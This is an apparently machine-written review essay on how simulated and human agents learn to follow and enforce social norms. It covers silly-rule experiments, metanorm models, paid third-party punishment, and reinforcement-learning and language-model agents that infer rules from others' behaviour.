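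If the benefit disappeared, the shared mark would be the likely explanation, but the networks might also have trouble with a change in the mark's appearance. *KAGE-Bench* (2026) describes agents trained from pixels as brittle to such changes. In *Zero-Shot Visual Generalization in Robot Manipulation* (2025), changing the colour of a table after training almost completely ruined a simulated robot's performance, while varying the colour during training reduced the problem. An agent that had only ever fired at violet targets might therefore ignore an orange one for reasons unrelated to norms. *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content* (2026) changes surfaces, lighting, objects and clutter one at a time to find out which of them an agent's behaviour depends on. A similar test in the berry world would recolour the mark while keeping the norm the same. If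 trained enforcers failed this test, their failure with a second norm would reveal little about enforcement.

A second control could match the number of targets by pairing each population that has two taboos with one that has only the pink taboo. Whenever an agent in the first population ate a teal berry, the software would mark a random agent in the second. Enforcers in both would have about the same number of extra targets, but only the first population would have a second norm. If both learned equally fast, the benefit of the silly rule would come from the extra targets. Doubling the number of pink berries would not work as a control, because it would also double the poison.

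The most direct test would introduce a new norm after training. Researchers could train populations with no taboo, one taboo or two, then forbid a blue berry, give its eaters a new mark, and measure how long each population took to punish them reliably. To measure compliance separately, they could put agents from each population among trained enforcers of the blue taboo whose weights are frozen, so that every agent being tested faced the same punishment. If the asymmetry holds, agents with experience of other taboos should be quicker to enforce the new one but no quicker to comply with it.

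The prediction about compliance matters as much as the one about enforcement, but so far only argument supports it, because agents in the existing experiment learned about both taboos at the same time. A network that has learned that eating teal berries leads to getting hit may already track the colours of the berries it eats, and so may need less experience to learn the same about pink ones. If so, compliance would transfer as well, and the two skills would differ less than Köster and colleagues suppose.

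### Learning who will enforce

In an earlier explanation of silly rules, by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the rules help agents find out how many members of their group punish violations. Some agents always punish violations and the rest never do. Every agent knows all the rules from the start, and the explanation does not involve practice.

Each simulated group has 100 members. In each interaction, the software picks one member as the potential victim and another as a bystander. A "scofflaw" from outside the group then breaks the rule unless the bystander is a punisher. Punishers give up a small amount, *c*, to signal that they are punishers, so everybody can see who they are in that interaction. Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 point if the scofflaw complies and loses 1 if he doesn't. Under a silly rule, the victim gains and loses nothing. Before any interaction, a member can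 leave the group for good and receive 0 from then on.

If θ is the share of punishers, an important interaction is worth

θ − (1 − θ) = 2θ − 1

points to the victim on average. Leaving aside the cost of signalling, membership is worthwhile if more than half the group are punishers. Each member starts with two numbers, α and β, and estimates θ as α/(α + β). It adds 1 to α whenever it meets a punisher and 1 to β whenever it meets a non-punisher.

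The numbers 30 and 20 give an estimate of 0.6, as do 1.2 and 0.8, but the second pair represents much less confidence. Encountering one non-punisher lowers the first estimate to 0.59 and the second to 0.4, so a member with little confidence may leave a good group after one bad experience.

Silly interactions provide more observations without putting the victim's points at risk. The density, *d*, is the share of all interactions that are silly. The researchers add silly interactions without changing the rate of important ones. At a density of 0.9, a member sees ten bystanders for every important interaction.

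If signalling is free, enough silly rules remove nearly all the uncertainty. The proof considers a member who stays for 1/√(1 − d) interactions and then decides, where *d* is the density of silly rules. As *d* approaches 1, this number grows without limit, while the expected number of important interactions the member faces, √(1 − d), approaches zero. At a density of 0.9999, the member sees 100 bystanders and expects to face 0.01 important interactions.

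When signalling has a cost, the value of silly rules depends on how much a group's members still have to learn. The simulations covered 1,000 groups in each of three situations, over a range of costs and densities.

| Situation | Actual share of punishers | Starting α and β | Effect of a high density of silly rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members are confident, and right | 0.6 | 30 and 20 | Groups shrank and collapsed more often as the cost rose |
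| Members have lost confidence for no good reason | 0.6 | 1.2 and 0.8 | At low cost, groups kept more members |
| Members have lost confidence, and punishers are now a minority | 0.4 | 1.2 and 0.8 | At low cost, groups collapsed sooner |

In the second situation, about 75 per cent of the groups with a density of 0.9 still existed after 250 time steps (each long enough for one important interaction on average), and they had 50 members on average. At lower densities, the surviving groups lost most of their members. In the third situation, members lose points by staying, so a quick collapse is better.

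In the first situation, groups with many silly rules collapsed rapidly when the cost of signaling was 0.02. At that cost and a density of 0.9, a punisher that signals in ten interactions loses 0.2 points, as much as a victim gains on average from the one important interaction among them.

Learning who enforces norms is a different benefit from getting better at enforcing them. A newcomer who watches her colleagues comment on badly turned mug handles learns who is likely to object to queue-jumping. If she comments on a handle herself, she gets better at objecting, a skill that trial-and-error learners, at least, can't gain just by watching. If she changes jobs, what she knows about her old colleagues becomes useless, but she may keep some of her skill.

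Under both explanations, a silly rule would help at first and become a burden once members had learned either how many punishers there are or how to punish. The temporary advantage in the berry world is therefore not evidence for one explanation over the other. The design of the berry world does favour practice, because the agents start with no ability to punish and have to learn it. In the 2019 model, punishing takes no skill, so practice can't help.

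The 2019 model also has a counterpart to the common mark, because a punisher in it punishes every violation. How a bystander responds to violations of a silly rule therefore perfectly predicts how they would respond to violations of an important one. Real colleagues may be less consistent. If the people who object to misplaced mug handles would not step in over a theft, watching them gives the newcomer false confidence. Researchers could test how much this matters by giving each member a separate type for silly rules and for important rules, and varying how often the two match.

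## Why would an agent learn to punish when punishing costs it something?

The simulations described so far did not have to explain why anybody punishes. In the berry world, the software rewarded each correct hit, and in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, some members of the group were punishers from the start. In an office, by contrast, someone who tells a colleague there is a queue usually gains nothing and may annoy them.

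An agent that learns only from its own rewards has a clear reason to follow a rule when others punish violations, but often has no reason to punish violations itself. Researchers have proposed several ways an agent could acquire a motive to punish, but each seems to work only under fairly specific conditions.

### Who pays for an orderly queue

Suppose ten people share a coffee machine. Someone who jumps the queue gains 2 points but loses 5 in embarrassment if a colleague remarks on it, so waiting is better when the chance of a remark is above 40 per cent.

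The colleague, however, loses 2 points to awkwardness when she speaks up. Her remark preserves an orderly queue, which is worth 1 point to each of the ten people, so she ends up 1 point worse off than if she had kept quiet. The office as a whole gains 3 points, even after subtracting her awkwardness and the man's embarrassment. Everybody would therefore like someone else to speak up.

Such second-order free-riding can undo compliance as well. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* describes how cooperators who never punish do better than those who punish, and gradually displace them, until too few punishers remain to deter free riders. In the office, people would learn to keep quiet, the chance of a remark would fall below 40 per cent, and people would again gain by jumping the queue.

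The man whose mug was first in the row has more to gain from complaining than a bystander does, because complaining may also win back his place. If it does, and the place is worth more than 1 point to him, he gains overall. Second-party punishment is therefore easier to explain than third-party punishment.

### Punishing people who let violations pass

In *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986), the political scientist Robert Axelrod suggested that groups may also punish those who fail to punish. His simulation has 20 agents with two traits, boldness and vengefulness, each of which takes one of eight values from 0 to 1. When an agent has a chance to defect, for example by jumping a queue, the software draws the probability that each other agent will see the defection. The agent knows this probability and defects if its boldness is higher. Each agent that sees a defection punishes it with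 a probability equal to its vengefulness.

| Event | Agent that acts | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Defects | +3 | −1 for each of the other 19 |
| Punishes a defector | −2 | −9 for the defector |
| Punishes an agent that let a defection pass | −2 | −9 for that agent |

After every four rounds, the most successful of these agents leave two copies of themselves, the least successful leave none, and a few random mutations occur. The agents don't learn from experience, but this process can represent people imitating whoever is doing well.

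Axelrod first ran the game without the metanorm, the last row of the table. Punishers then lose 2 points each time they punish and gain nothing, so vengefulness tends to fall and boldness to rise. His five runs of 100 generations ended in three different ways, but he correctly concluded that the norm would collapse in the long run. When he added the metanorm, an agent that ignored a defection risked losing 9 points for each of the 18 other agents that noticed. The norm took hold in all five runs.

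Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, ran Axelrod's game 1,000 times for up to a million generations. The norm was almost always in place after 100 generations, as Axelrod had found, but it usually collapsed in the long run.

The norm collapses because it deters defection so well. If every agent punishes, a defector gets ahead of the others only when the chance of being seen is below 4/169 (about 2.4 per cent). Defecting puts an agent 4 points ahead of each other agent, but if all the others saw it, it would lose 171 points and each punisher would lose 2, a difference of 169. The few defections that still occur are ones that hardly anybody sees. A witness who ignores one is just as unlikely to be seen doing so. Lenient agents therefore avoid the 2-point loss from punishing and do slightly better than vengeful ones. As vengefulness falls, leniency becomes even safer,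 and eventually bolder agents score higher.

Surprisingly, when Galan and Izquierdo raised the gain from defecting from 3 points to 10, the norm survived in almost every run. Agents then defected even when the risk of being seen was somewhat higher, so others more often caught witnesses who failed to punish a defection. A norm that people break now and then may therefore be more stable than one they hardly ever break.

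The norm also collapsed quickly when Galan and Izquierdo divided both metanorm payoffs by ten. They consider the smaller payoffs more realistic because people who grumble at a latecomer seldom grumble as much at colleagues who say nothing. The results varied a good deal with the rule for deciding which agents leave copies. Under one plausible alternative rule, the norm soon collapsed and almost never came back.

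The metanorm also relies on a single trait, vengefulness, to govern both punishing defectors and punishing those who let defectors off. If separate traits governed them, agents could punish defectors to avoid being punished themselves and leave others to punish the lenient. Galan and Izquierdo think the norm would then be unlikely to last. Axelrod treated compliance and enforcement as separate traits but assumed that agents willing to enforce a norm are also willing to enforce its metanorm. This is doubtful for people, since many who would tell off a queue-jumper would not tell off someone else for staying silent.

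### Why punishment can keep almost any rule in place

*Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1992) extends this idea with a model in which agents punish rule-breakers, as well as anyone who fails to punish a rule-breaker, anyone who fails to punish that agent, and so on without end.

In a simple model, an agent loses 3 points by following a rule, 1 by punishing somebody, and 5 by being punished. If everyone else follows the rule and punishes all lapses, including failures to punish, then an agent does best to do the same, because losing 3 points or 1 is better than losing 5. This result doesn't depend on what the rule achieves, so it is the same for a rule about queuing, a rule that mug handles must face the wall, and a rule that makes everybody worse off.

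*Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people would use punishment to maintain a harmful norm. Members of four-person groups could pay into a common pot that returned only 80 cents for every dollar, split equally, so each contribution made the group poorer. People contributed an average of 0.7 units per round when they could not punish one another and 3.4 units when they could. Groups with punishment earned less.

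High contributors did most of the punishing, and low contributors received most of it. In a second experiment, more than half the participants rated contributing nothing as very inappropriate. Participants probably brought a norm of generosity from situations where generosity does some good. The study is therefore good evidence that punishment can sustain a harmful norm that people already hold, but does not show that punishment could establish just any norm.

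It also shows that many people will punish at their own expense. Across this game and a version in which contributions neither helped nor harmed the group, 83 of the 116 people who could punish did so at least once, mostly citing fairness or a wish to raise contributions. The second reason may be partly selfish, because punishers receive a share of each unit that others contribute.

### Copying the majority

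An endless chain of punishment is hard to believe in. Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, say it "seems like a mathematical trick" and replace it with a finite number of stages plus a little conformity. People in their model copy whoever is successful, but they also tend to copy whatever is common. If *p* is the share of people who punish, it changes by

Δp = p(1 − p)[(1 − α)D + α(2p − 1)]

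where α is the weight of conformity and D is the payoff advantage of punishing, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. Without anyone to punish the lenient, D is negative, because punishing costs something. The conformity term is positive whenever more than half the group punishes, so it can keep punishment common if D is close enough to zero.

D is indeed close to zero when nearly everyone complies, because punishers then have hardly anyone to punish. Suppose people who mean to comply or punish fail to do so with probability *e*, punishing costs φ, and receiving punishment costs ρ. The conformity needed to keep punishment common is then roughly

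α ≈ eφ/ρ

If people make mistakes 1 per cent of the time and punishment lowers the target's payoff three times as much as the punisher's, α only has to be above about 0.0033.

Punishing those who fail to punish requires even less conformity, because it is needed only after two slips, one by the violator and one by someone who should have punished the violation. In groups of *N* people, each further stage multiplies the conformity required by *Ne*, which is 0.2 in a group of 20. As long as *Ne* is below 1, any amount of conformity is enough to make punishment stable at some stage. Stable punishment at that stage makes punishing worthwhile at the stage before, and so on back to the original norm. Henrich and Boyd, unlike Axelrod, treat each stage as a separate trait, so someone who punishes violators need not also punish those who fail to punish.

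Without punishment, α would have to exceed 0.5 to keep people cooperating. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the model scales payoffs so that the threshold would be 0.5 even if cooperating barely reduced an agent's payoff. But the main argument doesn't depend on the scaling. Punishing reduces an agent's payoff less often than cooperating, which reduces it every time, because punishment is needed only when someone fails to cooperate.

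When violations are rare, agents in Axelrod's game have no reason to punish, because nobody is caught letting a violation pass. In Henrich and Boyd's model, by contrast, agents lose little when violations are rare, because they seldom have to punish, and conformity gives them a reason to do so whether or not they would be caught failing to.

However, conformity also keeps a group from punishing if nobody in it already does, so it cannot explain how enforcement starts. Henrich and Boyd suggest that enforcement spreads between groups, for example when people imitate more prosperous neighbours. A newcomer to an office where people already speak up can do as they do, but she needs some tendency to copy others, which the berry agents lacked. Designers of artificial agents can also build in a motive to punish along with the group.

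### What reinforcement learners do

Agents that learn only from rewards conform only if doing so increases their reward. Some theorists have suggested that punishing could give an agent a good reputation, and that being preferred as a partner could then make up for what the agent loses by punishing. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2025) tested this in *Investigating the impact of direct punishment on the emergence of cooperation*, with groups of five agents playing the prisoner's dilemma. In this two-player game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

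Agents could punish each other after every round. In some populations, each player could punish its own partner, which Dasgupta and Musolesi call direct punishment. In others, two agents who had not taken part could punish one player each. A third set of populations allowed both. Every agent had a public reputation. It rose by 1 for cooperating and by 2 for punishing a defector, and it fell by 1 for defecting and by 3 for punishing a cooperator. In half of the set-ups, agents could use these reputations to choose partners, so those with a good reputation could play more often.

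An agent that punished another lost 10 points, and its target lost 3. If the target had defected, the punisher got back 7 points in one version, for a net loss of 3, and 12 in the other, for a net gain of 2. When punishing a defector meant a net loss, no population learned to punish or settled on cooperation, even with reputations and a choice of partners. When it meant a net gain, all of them learned to cooperate. Since the same kind of agent learned to punish in the second version, the agents in the first were evidently able to learn it but had no incentive to.

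Reputation may have failed partly because of credit assignment. Agents chose partners only once every ten rounds, and the network that decided whether to punish received the players' last moves but not their reputations as input. This would have made it hard to learn to connect a punishment with better partners later. These learners did not discover a reward for punishing through reputation, but that does not show that no learner could.

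The kinds of punishment also differed in the profitable version. Each population trained for 2,000 episodes of ten rounds, and Dasgupta and Musolesi repeated every experiment 20 times.

| Who can punish | Cooperation at the end | Total reward at the end | Punishment of cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| The partner | Lowest | Highest | Died out |
| Agents not involved | Higher | Lower | Continued |
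| Both | Highest, and reached soonest | Lowest | Continued |

Where only partners could punish, agents often punished cooperators at first. They began to target defectors after about 140 episodes, and cooperation rose rapidly at around 350. Köster and colleagues found the same order in the berry world, where the simulation also rewarded correct punishment. With partner-only punishment, the long period of defection gave agents plenty of practice at telling whom to punish. With third-party punishment, cooperation rose so early that agents may have met too few defectors to learn this properly, and their mistakes kept lowering the group's score.

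Agents learned both to play and to punish, even though they used a separate network for each skill and neither network could build on what the other had learned. This is some evidence that the two skills don't need shared knowledge, but the environment required very little knowledge. There were only two moves, and the punishing network received other agents' moves directly, so it didn't have to infer them from pixels.

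### Does it work to pay enforcers?

If 2 points are enough to make simple learners punish, a group might get its members to punish by paying them. Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, found that such payments destabilize cooperation among people. In their game, one person receives $20 and either keeps it or splits it equally with a second person. A third person can then take $5 or $10 from the first. Some punishers received a bonus for taking money, whatever the first person had done. The first person knew about the bonus but not its size.

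In the first experiment, 58 per cent of deciders split the money when there was no punisher, judging by the average earnings that Alam and Rai report for the second person. The figure was 59 per cent with an unpaid punisher and 49 per cent with a paid one. The pattern held across four experiments with 3,099 deciders in total.

In the second experiment, punishers who earned a bonus of 5 cents punished 72 per cent of selfish choices, compared with 51 per cent for unpaid punishers. They also punished 23 per cent of fair choices, compared with 8 per cent. At these rates, a decider who faces a $10 penalty would earn the following on average.

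| Choice | Unpaid punisher | Paid punisher |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the $20 | $14.90 | $12.80 |
| Split it | $9.20 | $7.70 |
| Advantage of keeping it | $5.70 | $5.10 |

Deciders shared less with paid punishers, even though keeping the money was slightly less attractive relative to splitting it, so their financial incentives cannot explain the drop. Bad experiences cannot explain it either, because sharing dropped in the first round with paid punishers, before those punishers had punished anyone.

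Alam and Rai argue that paying punishers obscures what punishment communicates. If a punisher profits, people can't tell whether she disapproves of selfishness or just wants the bonus. They can't be sure that sharing will spare them from punishment, and they may doubt that anyone expects them to share. In a separate experiment, 72 per cent of people who imagined playing with a paid punisher thought the game was about maximising earnings, compared with 53 per cent of those who imagined an unpaid one. Alam and Rai acknowledge that they can't yet separate the effect of fearing unfair punishment from the effect of the change in the perceived norm.

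In the third experiment, software punished accurately for eight rounds, taking $10 from everybody who kept the money and nothing from anybody who split it. Sharing increased over time with both kinds of punisher, but the difference between them did not shrink. Alam and Rai conclude that learning from punishment is an inefficient way to repair the damage. But their test was not very strong, because deciders ended up with $10 whichever choice they made, so their opinion of the punisher could easily still affect what they chose. A larger penalty would have made keeping the money worse than splitting it, and might have narrowed the difference.

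Paying the punishers no longer did much harm when Alam and Rai changed the rules and told deciders that punishers could act only against people who kept everything.

This last version is the closest to the simulations, in which punishing an innocent agent never earns a reward. The experiments therefore don't refute models that reward punishment, but those models rely on software that never rewards a mistaken punishment. In a real group, somebody has to check whether enforcers have earned their pay. Checking takes effort and benefits everyone, so second-order free-riding can reappear one level up, with people leaving the checking to others. The people affected may not demand such checks. When Alam and Rai let 399 people in the receiving role choose, 42.5 per cent picked a paid punisher, a larger share than picked an unpaid punisher or no punisher, although this lowered their expected earnings.

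Simple reinforcement learners would probably not react as people did to punishers being paid. They have no beliefs about why another agent punishes, and respond only to how often penalties follow each choice. At the punishment rates in the second experiment, a learner that cared only about its own money would keep the $20 whether or not the punisher was paid. If the penalty were $22, and deciders could go into debt, it would learn to share with paid punishers and keep the money with unpaid ones, the opposite of the human pattern.

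Such a learner could still come to distrust enforcers who earn a bonus, if it could see who they were and had often lost points to them after complying. People, by contrast, already had this distrust when they started the game. Agents built on language models might too, since they learn from what people write. Researchers could test this by having these agents play the same game with and without the bonus.

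## Can one learned model of a norm serve both tasks?

Whatever its motive for punishing, an agent has to know what to punish, and it needs much the same knowledge to comply. This is the strongest argument against treating enforcement and compliance as fully separate learning problems. If a telling-off taught the newcomer that she may not pass the mugs, it would be odd if she still had no idea whether a colleague may.

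This overlap isn't visible in the berry world, because enforcers can rely on the marks and don't need to know which berry is taboo. Sripada and Stich, by contrast, propose a single database of norms that serves both tasks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the mechanism that stores the norms also detects which of them apply and to whom.

Researchers have built several artificial agents with this kind of store. The designs make it plausible that the two skills can share knowledge of a norm, but none of the experiments tested whether one agent's model works well for both.

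### Learning from a public record of punishment

In the worlds that Vinitsky and colleagues use, agents can hit one another with a beam, but the software does not define any violations. Each time an agent has another in range and could fire, the software records the image the agent saw just before its decision and whether it fired. All the agents can read this record. Firing counts as disapproval and holding fire as approval. The researchers compare the record to gossip, or to a database that self-driving cars could share.

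Each agent trains its own classifier on the record. The classifier takes a single image, and an output of 0.5 or more counts as a prediction that the group would disapprove. According to the paper's appendix, cases with and without punishment carry equal total weight in training, however rare punishment is. A classifier trained this way should predict disapproval for any scene where agents fire more often than average. For example, if agents fire at 2 per cent of targets overall and at 6 per cent of grey ones, it should predict disapproval for grey targets.

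The agent also needs an incentive to act on these predictions, so it gains α for firing when its classifier predicts disapproval and loses β for firing when the classifier doesn't. In one world, α is 0.2, β is 0.4, and a berry is worth 1 or 2 points. In the other, α is 1, β is 2, and an apple is worth 1 point. As in the berry world, the designers reward correct punishment, but here the agent's own classifier determines what is correct.

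This arrangement amplifies weak patterns. If agents happen to hit grey targets slightly more often than other targets, the classifiers learn this pattern. Every agent then gains from hitting grey targets, which adds more such hits to the record. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect.

A separate network, the policy, chooses everything the agent does, including moving, eating and firing. It receives the classifier's yes-or-no output as an extra input, but the two networks share no layers. The policy learns to comply because a first hit freezes the agent for 25 time steps, and another within 50 steps takes away 10 points and removes the agent from the world for a while.

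| Part of the agent | Role in enforcement | Role in compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, trained on the public record | Identifies targets the group would punish | Its prediction reaches the policy, but nobody tested whether this helps |
| Reward for firing in line with the classifier | Supplies the motive to punish | None directly, though it leads other agents to punish violations |
| Ordinary rewards and penalties | Can also make it worth firing at a rival for food | Supply the motive to avoid hits |

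The classifier judges the scene in front of the agent, usually another agent within range, rather than an act the agent is considering. If it predicts disapproval of a blue neighbour, the agent might learn not to plant blue berries itself, but nothing in the design ensures this. The classifier most clearly leads to compliance through other agents, when one agent's classifier guides its punishment and another agent learns from being punished. This makes the agent a weaker example of a shared model than it first appears.

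The yes-or-no prediction is also more useful for deciding whether to punish than for deciding whether to comply. Whether an agent should stop working depends on its risk of being hit, but its policy receives the same "yes" whether that risk is 6 per cent or 60 per cent.

### What the classifier changed

In the planting world, 16 agents can plant red, green or blue berries. Each colour grows faster the more common it is, so the group does best if everyone plants the same one. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and the other half get twice as much from green. All of them would rather eat berries than plant them. In the other world, apples grow well only if agents concentrate on cleaning up one of two kinds of pollution, and all the agents would rather pick apples than clean.

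Vinitsky and colleagues compared groups of these agents with groups that used the same learning algorithm without the classifier, in 20 runs of the planting world and ten of the cleaning world. In the planting world, the most common berry took up more than half of the sites on average in groups with the classifier, and these groups earned more even after the penalties from hits. In the cleaning world, groups with the classifier also concentrated on one kind of pollution and earned more.

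The gain must have come from how the agents used the beam rather than from firing less, because the total number of hits stayed about the same in the planting world and rose in the cleaning world. In the planting world, the researchers compared an agent's chance of being hit when it planted the dominant colour with its chance when it planted another colour or didn't plant at all. The classifier helped create a large gap between the two, which gives agents a clear lesson about what to avoid. The lesson wasn't always a good one, since some groups settled on blue.

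When enforcers rely on a visible cue to decide whom to punish, agents learn to avoid looking like violators. This happened in an earlier version of the planting world, where agents that had eaten turned grey and looked like free-riders, even when most berries were already the dominant colour and there was little left to plant. The agents learned to recolour berries rapidly just to keep their own colour. The researchers then changed the world so that agents turned grey less often as one berry colour came to dominate.

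The researchers also tested changes to the design, with ten runs of the cleaning world for each. When agents trained their classifiers only on punishments they had seen themselves, groups earned less than with the public record but more than without a classifier. Setting α and β both to 0.9, slightly less than the value of an apple, reduced the group's reward a little. Letting the classifiers keep learning throughout training eventually reduced it much more.

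None of these changes withheld the classifier's prediction from the policy, so they don't show whether the prediction helps an agent comply. To find out, researchers could place newcomers among trained agents, switch off the newcomers' reward for firing, and give a trained classifier's predictions to only half of them. If those with the predictions complied sooner, knowing whom the group punishes would be helping them regulate their own behaviour.

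### Predicting criticism before acting

*Normative Modules* (Sarkar, Blair and colleagues, 2024) uses predicted sanctions for the other task, choosing the agent's own acts. The agent runs on the language model GPT-4 and joins a village of programmed agents who can harvest five kinds of fruit. Each round, one or more chieftains announce which fruit to harvest. In some versions the villagers all follow one of several chieftains, and in others they ignore the only chieftain. They criticise anyone who doesn't do the same.

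Before acting, the agent uses the language model to predict whether the community and each chieftain would criticise a given choice. The agent gives more weight to chieftains whose verdicts match the community's, and avoids choices that it expects to attract criticism.

When the villagers followed one of several chieftains, the agent picked the right fruit at least 90 per cent of the time, while a version without these questions often failed to do so consistently. When the villagers ignored the only chieftain, the agent needed enough critics to notice that they were ignoring him. It still picked a lot of the chieftain's fruit when there was one villager, but almost never did when there were five. The researchers ran each condition only three times, and the programmed villagers were presumably easier to predict than people.

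The agents could criticise one another in conversation, but Sarkar and colleagues scored only what their agent harvested. They describe the incentives to sanction as an open question. The agent would need little change to judge others, since it could ask the same question about a neighbour's harvest that it asks about its own. A yes would mean that the neighbour had probably broken the norm. The agent would still have to decide whether to speak up, and the design doesn't help it make that decision.

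### Inferring rules from what others pass up

The agents in Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's work come closest to using one model for both tasks, because they apply the same rules to others and to themselves. Their environment has apple orchards, a river and marked territories, and apples regrow more slowly as the river gets dirty. Each agent has the appearance of a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian".

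A learner starts with 68 candidate rules and gives each a probability of 5 per cent. The rules include prohibitions, such as not picking apples on somebody else's land, and duties, such as a cleaner having to clean the river once more than 30 per cent of it is dirty. The learner assumes that everybody else already knows the rules and mostly follows them while pursuing their own interests.

For each candidate rule *v*, the learner works out how good every action *a* would be in the current situation *s* if that rule were in force. It calls this value Q(*s*, *a*) and assumes that others choose actions with probability

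P(a | v) ∝ exp(Q(s, a))

so better actions are more likely but mistakes happen. After seeing what an agent actually does, it updates its belief in the rule by Bayes' rule. In terms of odds, this is

new odds = old odds × P(a | v) / P(a | no rule)

In a simplified example using the paper's payoffs, an apple is worth 1 point and breaking a prohibition loses the agent 1 point. An agent stands beside an apple on someone else's land and can either take it or walk on. If there is no rule, taking it is worth 1 and walking on is worth 0, so the agent walks on with probability 1/(1 + e), or about 27 per cent. If there is a rule, both options are worth 0, so the agent walks on with probability 50 per cent. Each time the learner sees somebody walk on, its odds that the rule exists rise by a factor of 1.86, and ten such observations raise its confidence from 5 to 96 per cent. Each time it sees somebody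 take an apple, the odds fall by about a third.

To make this calculation, the learner has to know which of another agent's possible acts would break the rule, and it then uses the same rule to plan its own acts. Learning what to do itself therefore includes one step of enforcement, classifying what others do. This is good support for a shared model, at least for agents that learn in this way.

In the experiments, agents choose a set of rules to follow when they plan, rather than weighing each rule by its probability. Some follow every rule they are at least 95 per cent sure of. Others draw a set of rules at random according to their beliefs, follow those for 10 or 15 time steps and then draw again. An agent normally plans to collect apples without breaking any prohibition it has accepted. When a duty comes up, it switches to planning to fulfil that duty.

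### How good is the newcomer's model?

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan placed one learner among three experienced agents who were certain of five norms. The learner had accepted 57 per cent of these norms on average after 150 time steps, and 83 per cent after 300. But by then only 32 per cent of the rules it had accepted were among the five. These averages imply that it had accepted roughly 13 rules, of which about nine were wrong.

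Some of the mistaken rules were close to real ones. A learner that has found the duty to clean at 30 per cent dirt may also accept a duty to clean at 40 per cent, because it updates each rule separately and the same behaviour supports both. Other mistaken rules prohibited things that nobody did. For example, the learner inferred that nobody may move while more than 55 per cent of the river is dirty, because regular cleaning kept the river from getting that dirty.

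Such errors can do more harm when an agent enforces norms than when it follows them. An agent that obeys a rule nobody holds misses some opportunities, though often only a few. If it enforced the rule, it would punish others who had done nothing wrong. This might be rare at first, because the agent inferred the rule from what the others never did. It would become more common if circumstances changed, for example if the cleaner fell behind and everyone kept walking beside a filthy river. A model accurate enough to help an agent avoid punishment may therefore be too inaccurate for deciding whom to punish.

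The duties also show that an agent can know a norm it will never have to follow. The learner was an egalitarian, so the cleaner's duty did not apply to it. If it learned that duty, it could use it to predict the cleaner's behaviour or to complain about a dirty river, but not to comply. A model that serves both tasks has to include whom each norm applies to, and some of its contents will be useful only for enforcement or only for compliance.

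### Do these agents sanction?

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan studied how agents learn the content of rules and left sanctions out of the experiments, partly because designers can often build in a motivation to comply. A built-in penalty for breaking a rule replaces punishment by other agents. With the five norms in force, groups collected more reward and fewer orchards dried out. Even three learners with no experienced agent to watch came to agree on some rules, many of them silly.

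The last of the 68 candidate rules is a duty to sanction anyone who violates a norm. The experienced agents' five norms did not include this duty, so the learner never saw anyone carry it out. Still, its inclusion among the candidates suggests how the model could unify enforcing norms and following them. If enforcement is itself a duty, an agent enforces one norm by complying with another, and the same learning and planning can handle both.

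Even then, the agent would have to learn the duty to sanction as a separate rule. It could be 99 per cent sure that taking a neighbour's apples is forbidden and only 10 per cent sure that it should sanction anyone who does. Learning about metanorms may also be slow, because a learner can see violations sanctioned only when they occur. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also mention other ways to add sanctions, such as a policy that agents learn because it deters violations.

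The lack of sanctions may have made some norms harder to pass on. In one experiment, old agents that died were replaced by new ones that didn't know the norms. A prohibition on picking too many apples survived even when each agent lived only 50 time steps, but duties did not reliably survive even with lifespans of 600. Agents redrew their rules every ten steps and often abandoned a duty halfway, and a young cleaner had only one older cleaner to learn from. If someone had complained whenever the river was dirty, the replacements might have learned of the duty to clean it without seeing a cleaner at work.

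### One belief, two decisions

An agent that uses a single, well-calibrated belief about a norm for both tasks may still do well to follow the norm without enforcing it, or to enforce it without following it. The illustration below is not from any of these papers, but it uses the berry-world payoffs. A berry is worth 4 points, a hit takes 35 points from its target, and the agent that fires gains 15 if the target is a violator and loses 20 if not. The illustration ignores delays and leaves out the coloured marks, so an enforcer that sees another agent eat a berry has to rely on its belief to judge whether the berry is taboo.

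Suppose the agent is 30 per cent sure that a berry is taboo, and the group punishes 60 per cent of violations. If the agent eats the berry, its expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.6 × 35 = 6.3 points. That exceeds the 4 points it gains from eating, so it should not eat the berry. If it fires at another agent for eating one, its expected payoff is 0.3 × 15 − 0.7 × 20 = −9.5 points, so it should not punish.

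| How sure the agent is of the taboo | Share of violations punished | Points from eating the berry | Points from hitting an eater | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | −2.3 | −9.5 | Comply, don't punish |
| 60% | 60% | −8.6 | +1 | Comply and punish |
| 90% | 10% | +0.85 | +11.5 | Eat the berry and punish others for it |

When the group punishes 60 per cent of violations, complying is worthwhile once the agent is more than 19 per cent sure of the taboo, while punishing is worthwhile only above 57 per cent. An agent that gains confidence gradually would therefore start complying before it starts punishing, even though it learned only one thing. This order is the opposite of the one in the berry world, which is another reason not to draw strong conclusions from which skill appears first.

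The confidence an agent needs to punish others stays at 57 per cent however rarely the group punishes violations, but the confidence it needs to comply rises as enforcement weakens. The two are equal when the group punishes 20 per cent of violations. Below that rate, an agent can be confident enough to punish others but not to comply itself. The hypocrite in the last row of the table has no gap in its knowledge and needs no special motive beyond the reward for correct punishment.

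The agent in the first row may have learned about the taboo even though it never punishes. If an experimenter reduced the penalty for a mistaken hit and the agent then fired at the right targets, that would show what it had learned.

### Judging and acting without adding up rewards

The illustration assumes that an agent works out the expected reward of each decision separately. Some theories connect the two skills more closely. Babitz and Eldar (2025), in *How social norms emerge*, start from "actor-critic" learning, in which one part of the learner chooses actions and another evaluates them. They propose that in social settings other people act as critics too. Their simulated groups developed several features of real norms, including conformity within groups and diversity between them. If people judge others with the same critic they use on themselves, learning to evaluate their own acts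 would also improve their judgement of others, though they would still differ in how readily they voice criticism.

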